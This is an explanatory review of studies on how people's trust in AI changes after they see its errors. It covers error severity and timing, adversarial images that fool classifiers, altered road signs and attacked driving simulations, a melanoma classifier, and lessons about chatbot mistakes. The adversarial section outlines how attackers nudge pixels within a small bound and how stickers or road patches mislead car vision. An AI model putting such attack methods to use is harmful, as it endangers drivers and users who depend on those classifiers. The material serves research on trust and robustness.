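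The visibility of the errors seems the best-supported explanation for the conflict with Papenmeier and colleagues, because the acceptance rates show it directly. People may still lose slightly more trust after easy errors than after hard ones, even when they notice every error. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image before an automated aid advised them. The aid's failures reduced trust slightly more when people had got the answer right themselves, though the difference was only marginally significant.

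Errors that people miss matter more for overtrust than errors that offend them. Participants overestimated the labels most when the wrong labels were on sentences they could not judge themselves. A patient reading a chatbot's medical advice is in the same position.

### How serious the error is and when it comes

The strangeness of an error only partly determines how much trust people lose. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators or social media moderators and watch an AI classify 14 images. Most saw the AI make one error, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The error was either serious or minor, and came first, last or at a random point.

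Trust averaged 2.72 on a five-point scale when the AI made a serious error at the end and 3.35 when it made a minor one at the end, though it got 13 of the 14 images right in both cases. Particular groups differed significantly only in the military setting, where one participant complained of "a scenario where a human would not have made that mistake". Some moderators who saw an early error said the correct answers afterwards had persuaded them to trust the AI.

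Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people, so the details are uncertain. When Freel and colleagues left out people who had seen no error, the severity and timing of errors each still mattered, but the finding that serious errors did more damage at the end was no longer statistically significant. The study also measured only stated trust.

Timing could still explain part of the parents' strong reaction, since they saw the chatbot's useless answers last. Anthis and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the order of the diagrams for some participants, so the errors on simple diagrams came early for some and late for others. If a lecturer ends on an absurd failure, the audience's trust may drop sharply, then partly recover once they go back to a chatbot that mostly works.

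### From one error to the next task

Even people who draw sensible conclusions from an error may learn little about similar tasks. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans compares an AI's abilities to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI can do correctly. Between them it has to work from the nearest known answers, and the planks sag most in the middle of long spans. At a distance d from one end of a span of length X, the expected squared error is:

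d × (X − d) ÷ X

If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. This is the inspection paradox. Similarly, users run into an AI's weak areas more often than a simple average of its areas would suggest.

The expected error is 2 in the middle of a long span, about 0.9 at one metre from either end, and never more than 0.5 on a short span. The average over the whole bridge is 1.13, so the bridge as a whole is too risky for a user who can tolerate an error of up to 1. But if that user could see the pylons, they could safely use all of each short span and the first and last 1.2 metres of each long one, about 43% of the bridge. A failure demonstration shows users one weak plank. They may rightly become warier of the whole bridge, but they still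 won't know which parts are safe.

Adding pylons shortens every span but does not necessarily make the bridge more even. If spans of 2 and 8 metres shrink by half, to 1 and 4 metres, the user still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. In the model, an AI can therefore improve steadily and still have weak spots that surprise people.

Users can learn where the AI is reliable by testing it, but they learn from each test only about tasks they regard as similar. Gans shows that this learning can be quick in a narrow job with fixed templates and slow when the tasks are varied. The diagram experiment was an easy case because difficulty depended mainly on the number of boxes, and ten examples covered the range. A chatbot's users ask about everything from recipes to contracts, and ten examples would leave most of those tasks untested.

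This is a theory rather than evidence about real users, and real abilities may not be arranged like a bridge. But it suggests how a demonstration's lesson can become outdated, because users who avoid a task won't notice when a newer model can do it. For example, someone who stopped asking chatbots to count letters in 2024 may still think they can't.

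## Images altered to fool a classifier: road signs and skin lesions

In a well-known adversarial example, a program correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After researchers alter the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, the program labels the photograph a gibbon.

Researchers have since asked drivers about altered road signs, and the drivers expected AI to read almost any sign that they could read themselves. Car owners who saw a simulated crash caused by a doctored road trusted AI less, but nearly all of them missed that somebody had tampered with the road. Members of the public who were told that rotating a photograph of a mole could change an AI's diagnosis rated the AI's predictions slightly higher than people who had learned least about it.

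### How an adversarial example works

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and returns a probability for each category it knows. A slight change to one pixel changes those probabilities slightly. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which way to nudge each pixel to make the right answer less likely, or a chosen wrong answer more likely. The attacker then nudges all the pixels at once and repeats the process until the label changes. To keep the picture looking the same, the attacker usually sets a limit, ε, on every change:

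|new value − old value| ≤ ε

Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, explain that an attack can succeed even when no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by more than 2 (ε = 2). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, so small changes to many of them can add up to a different answer from the classifier.

Random noise doesn't fool classifiers in this way. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested their alterations on two classifiers they hadn't used to design them. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. When the researchers turned the same alterations upside down before adding them, the classifiers changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers, so the classifiers had been responding to a precise pattern in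 which people see nothing meaningful.

That contrast made the adversarial example the standard illustration of how machine perception differs from ours. It helped that an alteration designed for one classifier often fools others with a different design or training data, so the weakness is not limited to one program. The press soon reported a more alarming example than the panda. Inquirer Technology's *Automated cars get confused by vandalized street signs* (2017) described a stop sign that a computer mistook for a speed limit sign after researchers put "love" and "hate" stickers on it.

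Researchers still dispute why such pictures exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They collected pictures that a classifier would label a cat with more than 90% confidence and estimated the number of independent directions in which those pictures varied. The number was about 3,060 for small images with 3,072 colour values, compared with between 10 and 20 for real photographs of one kind of object. The classifier therefore labels as cats a vast number of pictures that look like static to a person, and some of them lie very close to any photograph of a dog or an aeroplane.

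Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 classifiers and found that those with narrower categories resisted attacks better, but even the most resistant had categories far broader than the range of real photographs. Comparing them with ordinary photographs probably exaggerates the gap between classifiers and people, because people also recognise cats in cartoons and grainy pictures, which such a sample leaves out.

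### People are swayed too, but much less

Images altered to fool a classifier can also mislead people who see them briefly, although such alterations are usually said to affect only machines. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the researchers had altered the picture towards the wrong label than when they had added the same alteration upside down, so a general loss of picture quality does not explain the errors. In some trials neither label was right, and people shown an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for instance, tended to choose "dog" over "cat". However, the alterations were large enough to notice, and they generally did not change what people saw when they had unlimited time.

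A later Google DeepMind study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. The 389 participants saw pairs of almost identical pictures. Both might show the same omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the participant had to say which looked more like a cat. When no colour value was changed by more than 2, people picked the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to design the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time.

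So the alterations affected both people and the network, but they moved people only 2 points from chance and the network 35 points. Elsayed and Mozer, who worked on the study, say participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Participants also still saw an omelette, while a classifier under attack labels the image a cat.

Other evidence on how far people and machines agree is mixed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess which label a machine had given to a strange picture, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when they controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and the labels people could choose from.

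Developers can also train classifiers to resist small alterations, and the alterations that still fool these classifiers sometimes fool people too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an altered picture of a house that both the classifier and most people misidentified as a road.

However, making a classifier resistant to attack does not make it categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, on each of which two attack-resistant classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each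 of the four classifiers used to generate the pictures predicted it only about 50% of the time.

The design guaranteed that the classifiers would agree with people 50% of the time on average, because a person can side with only one of two classifiers that disagree. Results from 17 other attack-resistant classifiers, not used to make the pictures, are more informative. Those classifiers agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

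The evidence supports only the claim that a change most people would ignore can completely alter a classifier's answer. A lecturer who shows the panda image and concludes that machines see nothing as we do goes further than the evidence allows.

### What drivers expect of altered signs

Drivers of partly automated cars need that lesson because they have to take over when the car misreads something. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, tested whether drivers already know it. The researchers recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166, excluding the rest because they had no driving licence, had apparently used software to fill in the survey, or had failed attention checks.

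Participants saw 22 pictures covering 11 kinds of road sign, each in four versions. For every picture, they rated two statements from 1 to 7: that it showed, say, a stop sign, and that current AI technology would classify it as one. Nobody told them that some of the pictures contained attacks.

| Version of the sign | Average rating, self and AI combined | Should AI read it correctly, according to the researchers? |
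|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 | Yes |
| Altered almost invisibly | 6.16 | No |
| Altered visibly | 6.15 | No |
| Pixels scrambled | 2.54 | No |

Across all four versions, participants rated the AI's vision slightly below their own (5.18 versus 5.33), and the size of the gap did not differ reliably between versions. They showed human projection, expecting AI to fail on the scrambled pictures, where they failed themselves, and to succeed everywhere else.

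The equal ratings for the nearly invisible alterations are weak evidence of overtrust, because participants could hardly tell those pictures from the originals and may just not have suspected tampering. The visible alterations are a better test, and ratings barely changed for those either.

An earlier study, *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022), found that people did expect AI to have some trouble. In it, 205 students saw a stop sign with and without a visible multicoloured film over it. With the film, their ratings of the AI fell from 4.50 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, while their ratings of themselves fell only from 4.96 to 4.92. The later study may have missed such a drop because it included scrambled pictures, and an oddly coloured sign looks readable next to those.

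Both studies call the high ratings an overestimate because the inventors of the visible attack had cut a classifier's accuracy to 0%. But that was a research classifier, and cars on sale were much harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. One reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it.

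A driver who expected a car to read a stop sign with stickers on it was wrong about the classifier in the research paper but would usually have been right about these cars. Someone who had learned from the news in 2017 that a few stickers fool a self-driving car would have predicted their behavior less accurately.

### Watching the car go wrong

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed people the consequences of an attack. Of the 100 American car owners they recruited, only eight had any experience of autonomous driving. Participants first rated statements such as "I can trust AI in autonomous driving" on a seven-point scale and judged pictures of altered and unaltered roads and signs. Each then watched one of two simulated drives of about 11 seconds and rated the statements again.

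In one video, shown to 43 people, a dirty-looking patch that an attacker had put on the road made the car lose track of its lane, swerve left and hit an oncoming truck. In the other, shown to 57 people, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it, without an accident.

People who watched the crash trusted AI in autonomous driving less afterwards and became warier of it. Those who watched the stop-sign video did not become warier, and the gap in trust between the two groups widened. But most of the stop-sign group did not notice a failure. When asked what had happened, 54 of the 57 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned something wrong with the sign. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that it did not look like a violation. The stop-sign result is therefore weak evidence about how people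 respond to a failure they have recognised, and it does not show that only a serious failure changes people's minds.

The crash was obvious, but the 43 people who saw it could not easily tell what had caused it. Of these, 28 blamed a malfunction or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several thought the car had hit ice, and one wrote that the mark on the ground "could have been a patch of black ice". Neither group believed that an attack had caused what they saw, and the crash group thought an accident was much more likely.

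The researchers had not called the scenes attacks, so participants had little reason to think of one. The participants' explanations still matter for failure demonstrations, because some mistook a failure unlike any human one for a familiar accident. They blamed ice, which might send a human driver into a truck, whereas a dirty patch on a dry road would not. They trusted the car less afterward, but their reason would make them careful in freezing weather and not on a dry road with odd markings.

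The crash may also have lowered trust simply because it was a crash, since Freel and colleagues found that serious errors damage trust more than minor ones. No group in this study watched a car crash for an ordinary reason such as worn brakes, so the study cannot show whether the strangeness of the error made any difference. It also measured what people said about trust and taking control, not whether they would take over at the right moment.

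Publicity may have taught people something about the stop sign specifically. When participants judged the pictures before the videos, they doubted the AI's ability to recognise the altered stop sign more than their own, but this was not the case for the dirty road. In their slides on the study, the researchers note that stop-sign attacks had been around for some time and that the public might know of them. If so, people had learned about the example but not the weakness behind it, much as the Berlin trainees learned only about the function that had failed. This is speculative, since nobody asked the participants what they had heard.

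Of the 43 viewers of the crash, 34 wanted the car to give an alert, and 18 wanted it to explain its errors. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) have since tested explanations in a driving simulator (*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*). Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit depends on the type of attack.

### When a rotated photograph changes the diagnosis

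An attacker is not always necessary. If a patient photographs a mole twice, the second picture may be a little darker, blurred or at a different angle. A doctor would see the same mole, but an AI may give a very different answer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people who learn this trust such a system more accurately. (XAI stands for explainable AI, which displays some of the grounds for its answers.)

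The 418 participants were British adults selected to match the population in age, sex and region. Each judged 15 predictions by a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. With each picture of a mole, they saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely melanoma was, a second score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. The 10% who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

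Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. The first had no examples. The second showed two confident predictions by the AI, the third two unconfident ones, and the fourth one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, and demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same mole could greatly change the AI's output. The table gives each group's average ratings, combining trust and trustworthiness because participants hardly distinguished between them.

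| Introduction | Trust in the predictions | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 | 73 |
| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the effect of small changes | 73 | 75 |

People who saw the AI's weakness trusted its predictions about six points more than people who saw no examples, and judged them about six points more accurate. Both differences remained after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for what people knew about AI and skin cancer and how inclined they already were to trust AI. The two groups also differed on a general questionnaire about trust in the system, but that difference disappeared after the adjustment.

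The ratings indicate that people became less cautious when limitations were disclosed. A reader could easily assume the opposite from the paper's abstract, which says that only this disclosure reliably affected calibration.

The demonstration had no clear effect in either direction. The fourth group is the better comparison for the last group because the two differed only in whether they saw the demonstration, and the differences between their results were two or three points and not statistically reliable. The group with no examples saw neither the small changes nor any sample predictions, so comparing it with the last group does not show that admitting a weakness raises trust. The last group did take in the demonstration, since it scored higher than the others on questions that checked whether participants had noticed the information about limitations.

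The confident and unconfident examples did not differ reliably in their effects either. This is weaker evidence against failure demonstrations than it seems, because an unconfident prediction is not necessarily wrong, and a careful doctor would also report low confidence in a doubtful case.

### Why the warning may have had so little effect

Every group also read that AI and people may reach their conclusions by very different methods, but that "this does not affect the validity of the predictions". The last group read this soon after a demonstration that rotating a picture could change the AI's answer, which gave them a reason to dismiss the demonstration. Since all five groups read the sentence, it cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have weakened any effect of the demonstration. A company introducing a medical app might well include similar reassurance.

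Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The study used five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in how much people trusted the predictions, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%, so on this measure the cases mattered only slightly more.

The gap looks much larger for calibration, where the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation and the introduction about 3%. But the researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's average rating and figures such as the AI's accuracy on that person's set, and those figures differ from set to set. If everyone had rated every prediction 70 without looking at it, the distances would still have varied with the set. The 31% is therefore poor evidence that people noticed how well the AI was doing.

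This measure averages each person's ratings, so it also doesn't show whether people calibrated their trust from case to case. A better test would be whether the demonstration made people trust the AI less in cases where its reliability score was low.

Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to learn because the researchers did not tell them which moles were melanomas. They saw scores and coloured maps, and could only guess which predictions were wrong. The students in Berlin, by contrast, learned from an aid's failures with an experimenter pointing out what they had missed.

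Participants also did not have to act on a prediction. All the measures were ratings, so the study cannot show whether people who had seen the demonstration would be more likely to get a second opinion after a reassuring score. A user at home could respond to the warning by photographing the mole again from another angle and checking whether the answer changed, but participants had only one fixed picture of each mole.

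## Teaching people about chatbot errors: school and health experiments

In October 2024, 36 pupils in their final year at Estonian high schools solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong. Overall, they followed 52.1% of the wrong advice. Just over half of the pupils had first read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, with screenshots of its mistakes. These pupils followed nearly as much wrong advice as the others and rejected almost twice as much correct advice.

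Other lessons have had better results. French pupils who practised with a chatbot for two hours became more willing to question its answers, and Australians who watched a short animation said they would avoid asking ChatGPT risky health questions. But those lessons dealt with ordinary errors or gave general warnings, so they are weak evidence about the effect of showing people non-humanlike failures.

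### A text about strange errors

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, took eight maths competition puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger than those in the study. They used GPT-4o to solve the puzzles and kept four correct solutions and four wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first. Pupils saw each puzzle with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and either accepted its answer or chose from four others.

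All the pupils read a short introduction to ChatGPT's strengths. The 19 pupils randomly assigned to the intervention group then read that ChatGPT predicts the next word and "does not think or experience the world like humans do". They saw examples of its failures, such as treating a question about "now" and "last week" as a simple sum and inventing an Olympic medallist. They also read a direct description of jagged performance, which said that ChatGPT can explain quantum physics and then fail at the simplest logic problem. The text ended with tips, such as asking the same question several times.

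| | Read about errors (19 pupils) | Read only the introduction (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice adopted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Share of rejected advice that was wrong | 58% | 70% |

Only the difference in how often pupils rejected correct advice was statistically significant. Half of the advice was wrong, so a pupil who rejected advice at random would have been right 50% of the time. The pupils who had read about errors rejected more advice than the others but were worse at choosing which advice to reject.

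This looks like a general loss of trust. Puppart and Aru doubt that explanation, because pupils who trusted ChatGPT less should also have adopted less of its wrong advice. But the pupils did adopt slightly less of it, and with so few pupils the true effect could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Similarly, pupils who took longer over their decisions adopted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

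Rejecting wrong advice did little to help the pupils. Of the 69 times they rejected it, they went on to find the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Perhaps they couldn't solve the puzzles, or perhaps they didn't try very hard, since everyone entered the same prize draw regardless of score.

The pupils also overlooked strange errors in ChatGPT's working, which are easy to catch only for someone who reads it. In a puzzle about weighing objects, 19 of the 36 pupils used ChatGPT's answer even though its working gave one object a weight of −200 grams.

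### Two hours of practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer and more practical lesson at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed common problems in chatbots' answers as a class, then split into small groups, each with a goal and a prompt to type into a chatbot. The groups predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt if necessary.

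Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, so that the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Whether they judged an answer correct also depended more on whether the prompt was good, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as better judgement. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others.

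The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups were not random and one may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they could not check each judgement against the answer the pupil had seen. They relied instead on separate tests in which the poor prompts usually produced poor answers.

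It is also unclear whether the workshop made pupils more selective. Workshop pupils also accepted somewhat fewer of the good prompts (74% against 79%), and they were not reliably better at telling good prompts from poor ones overall. However, pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils scored no lower when they did this, probably because they had learned what a prompt needs to contain. In the Estonian study, pupils who rejected correct advice from ChatGPT were certain to get the puzzle wrong, because the options they then saw did not include its answer.

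Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items in a survival exercise, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Some learned to write prompts that discourage sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. The assistant then copied users' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but its advice still included some of the users' mistakes.

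*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that deliberately exposes pupils to errors. Pupils write instructions for their own chatbot, and if the instructions are vague, the tool secretly replaces the chatbot's replies with fluent but false ones until the instructions improve. These plausible errors are closer than absurd ones to what pupils will meet later. But some pupils might conclude that a chatbot with good instructions doesn't make things up.

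### Advice on which questions to ask

The Australian health trial is the best evidence that a short lesson can make people selective, at least in what they say they will do. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, recruited adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. At random, 191 watched an animation of under four minutes, 203 looked at seven images with the same content, and 198 saw a poster on healthy eating. (The abstract puts the last group at 205, but the three groups would then add up to more than the 592 people in the analysis.)

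Participants then rated seven health questions from 1 (would definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (would definitely try). Four were general, such as what gout is, and three asked for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout.

| Average on a five-point scale | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask the general questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
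| Would ask for personal advice | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT afterwards | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Trust in ChatGPT fell, yet people remained just as willing to use it for general questions. With a trust questionnaire alone, this would have looked like an indiscriminate loss of trust. The lesson probably had this selective effect because it named the kinds of question to avoid, and only some of the test questions were of those kinds. The Estonian text also named weak spots, including maths and logic, but every puzzle in that test involved maths or logic, so the warning could not help pupils tell right solutions from wrong ones.

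However, the test was easy. The images included examples of questions to try and questions to avoid, and participants then said whether they would ask questions of the same two kinds. Anyone who had understood the message would know which answers the researchers hoped for. The lesson's public version, Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, has a quiz about a relative with gout that closely follows the trial's questions. Ayre and colleagues also point out that people often don't do what they intend. Someone with a worrying blood test result may ask ChatGPT about it even after saying they wouldn't.

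The lesson warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, sometimes makes up references, and doesn't know the user's medical history. The lesson included no strange failures. The researchers wrote it between November 2023 and May 2024, so its list of risky questions reflects the ChatGPT of that time. A list like this is easy to follow, but it needs updating as the models improve.

### A warning about AI in general

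People who learn to distrust AI as a source may still believe what it writes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Some participants read a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The article carried a human author's name for some readers and ChatGPT's for others. A control group read something harmless instead. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they agreed with claims about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

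Before reading the article, some participants read a warning that AI repeats human biases, cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate, and can "produce absurd claims and be outright false". The warning reduced their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, which says that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence.

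In the second experiment, the article contained invented experts and statistics, and the warning described exactly this kind of fabrication. The article's influence was about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller with the warning, just short of statistical significance, so the warning may have helped a little. A correction after the article significantly reduced its influence. The correction said fact-checkers had found the article's evidence largely incorrect, and it listed criticisms of the theory. When people got both the warning and the correction, their views did not differ reliably from those of people who had never read the article.

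Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read only the warning were suspicious of the article but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with it. The pupils who rejected ChatGPT's solution and then guessed were in a similar position. The article was about as persuasive when it was attributed to ChatGPT as when it was attributed to a human, so people may not have paid much attention to its source.

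The correction alone did not reliably lower trust in AI. Participants had just learned that a ChatGPT article was misleading, which amounts to a failure demonstration, but they don't seem to have generalised from it. People make the same kind of error when they write one-sided articles and invent statistics. All the AI articles on economics in these experiments were misleading, so the researchers could not tell whether the warning would also have made people reject accurate ones.

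### Ten answers to one question

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) let people see for themselves that a chatbot does not work like a person. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Users of ordinary chatbots don't see this variation because they get one answer at a time. The study showed 19 people, nearly all students, GPT-4's output in three formats. Each person saw a single answer, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted.

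Five participants got a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten chatbot answers, eight began by naming Keira, who cannot have an elder brother because she is the oldest. One of these eight then explained why Keira's brother must be younger and concluded that the answer was Clarissa. Hardly anyone who can write such fluent explanations would contradict themselves like this, so the puzzle demonstrated a non-humanlike failure to these five people.

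Across all 19 participants, seeing ten answers made no significant difference to ratings of trust or humanlikeness. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Most participants had questions on which the answers largely agreed, such as whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and many were computer science students who already saw little humanity in machines.

The interviews are more informative because they show people drawing opposite conclusions from the variation in the model's answers. After seeing contradictory answers to the logic puzzle, one participant decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another rated the model "very lifelike" because its responses were so varied. A participant who had asked who invented the lightbulb took the variety as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable", and one who had asked for advice on work-life balance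 pointed out that a person would also answer differently each time.

One participant who saw the logic puzzle decided that the model was poor at logic but good at summarising information. A demonstrator would hope for this result, because the participant learned when to be careful.

Others treated agreement between answers as proof. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Relying on agreement would have failed on the logic puzzle, where most of the answers gave the same wrong person. The Estonian text's advice to ask a question several times and choose the most suitable response has the same problem.

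### What users say about their own trust

Most people learn about chatbot errors by using chatbots rather than in a lesson. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about made-up chatbot answers. Of the 187 who used chatbots, about two-thirds had noticed such answers. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large fall.

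Many participants described adjusting their trust to the task. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Overall, 38% said they always checked its answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Ryser and colleagues conclude that fabricated answers lead people to calibrate their trust rather than lose it altogether.

The survey supports this only as a description of how people see themselves. The researchers did not observe anyone checking an answer, and some participants said both that they always checked and that they relied on ChatGPT's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Several people said they checked only when an answer seemed strange. This catches absurd errors but misses plausible ones, including most fabricated answers.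 An invented source, for example, looks like any other, even though it would be odd for an expert to invent one with complete confidence.

The survey also included a small failure demonstration, an example of a made-up answer. At least two people hadn't known that chatbots make up answers, and they seem to have lost trust immediately. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", and the other, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to give it up. Neither said which answers deserved more suspicion. Another participant treated the error as normal, remarking that ChatGPT "can make mistakes like a human."

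### Telling, showing and practising

Of the lessons and experiments, only the Estonian text and the contradictory logic answers used clearly strange failures. Only the Estonian and French studies observed how people used AI when they saw a mix of good and bad output.

| Lesson or experiment | Method | Kind of error | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian text | Telling, with screenshots | Several strange failures, plus made-up facts | Right and wrong solutions |
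| French workshop | Telling, then practice | Ordinary: vague or incomplete answers | Good and poor prompts, and the answers to them |
| Australian health materials | Telling, with examples of questions | General warnings | Whether to ask, without seeing an answer |
| American source warnings | Telling | General warnings, with a mention of absurd claims | One misleading article |
| Ten GPT-4 answers | Showing | Strange contradictions in the logic puzzle, mostly harmless variation elsewhere | The model, by questionnaire |

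The two school studies differed in length and in how they tested pupils, so their results do not establish that practice works and reading does not. The French workshop lasted two hours, while the Estonian pupils spent about four minutes on their text. In the test, French pupils could apply what they had learned by rewriting a prompt or asking a follow-up question. The Estonian text recommended similar steps, but its readers then saw only a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and could not ask the chatbot anything. A fairer comparison would give both groups a working chatbot.

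One plausible advantage of practice over a text or a screenshot is feedback. The French pupils predicted whether a prompt would work and then found out. The Berlin training studies, which directly compared telling people about failures with showing them, also gave trainees feedback on the failures they had missed, and those trainees became more watchful. Nobody has yet run such a comparison with chatbots and strange failures.

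*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, treats scepticism, checking and reliance as separate outcomes, and the studies here support that distinction. The American warning made people more sceptical but did not much change what they believed. In the French study, pupils' self-rated attitudes to AI and thinking habits did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but that may not mean they would catch more errors.

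### Proposals to inoculate users

Some researchers want to treat exposure to AI errors as a kind of vaccination. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people resist persuasion better if they have already practised refuting a weak version of an argument. Others have since used this idea, called inoculation, against misinformation. Spearing and colleagues' warning was a form of inoculation aimed at the source rather than at particular arguments. They suggest it might work better if people experienced AI making mistakes.

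In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) applies the theory to AI courses he had already developed through his own teaching. He noticed the connection only afterwards. He argues that learners are first impressed by AI, then disillusioned when it fails them, and only then learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert. He thinks telling students that chatbots make things up cannot replace the experience of being fooled.

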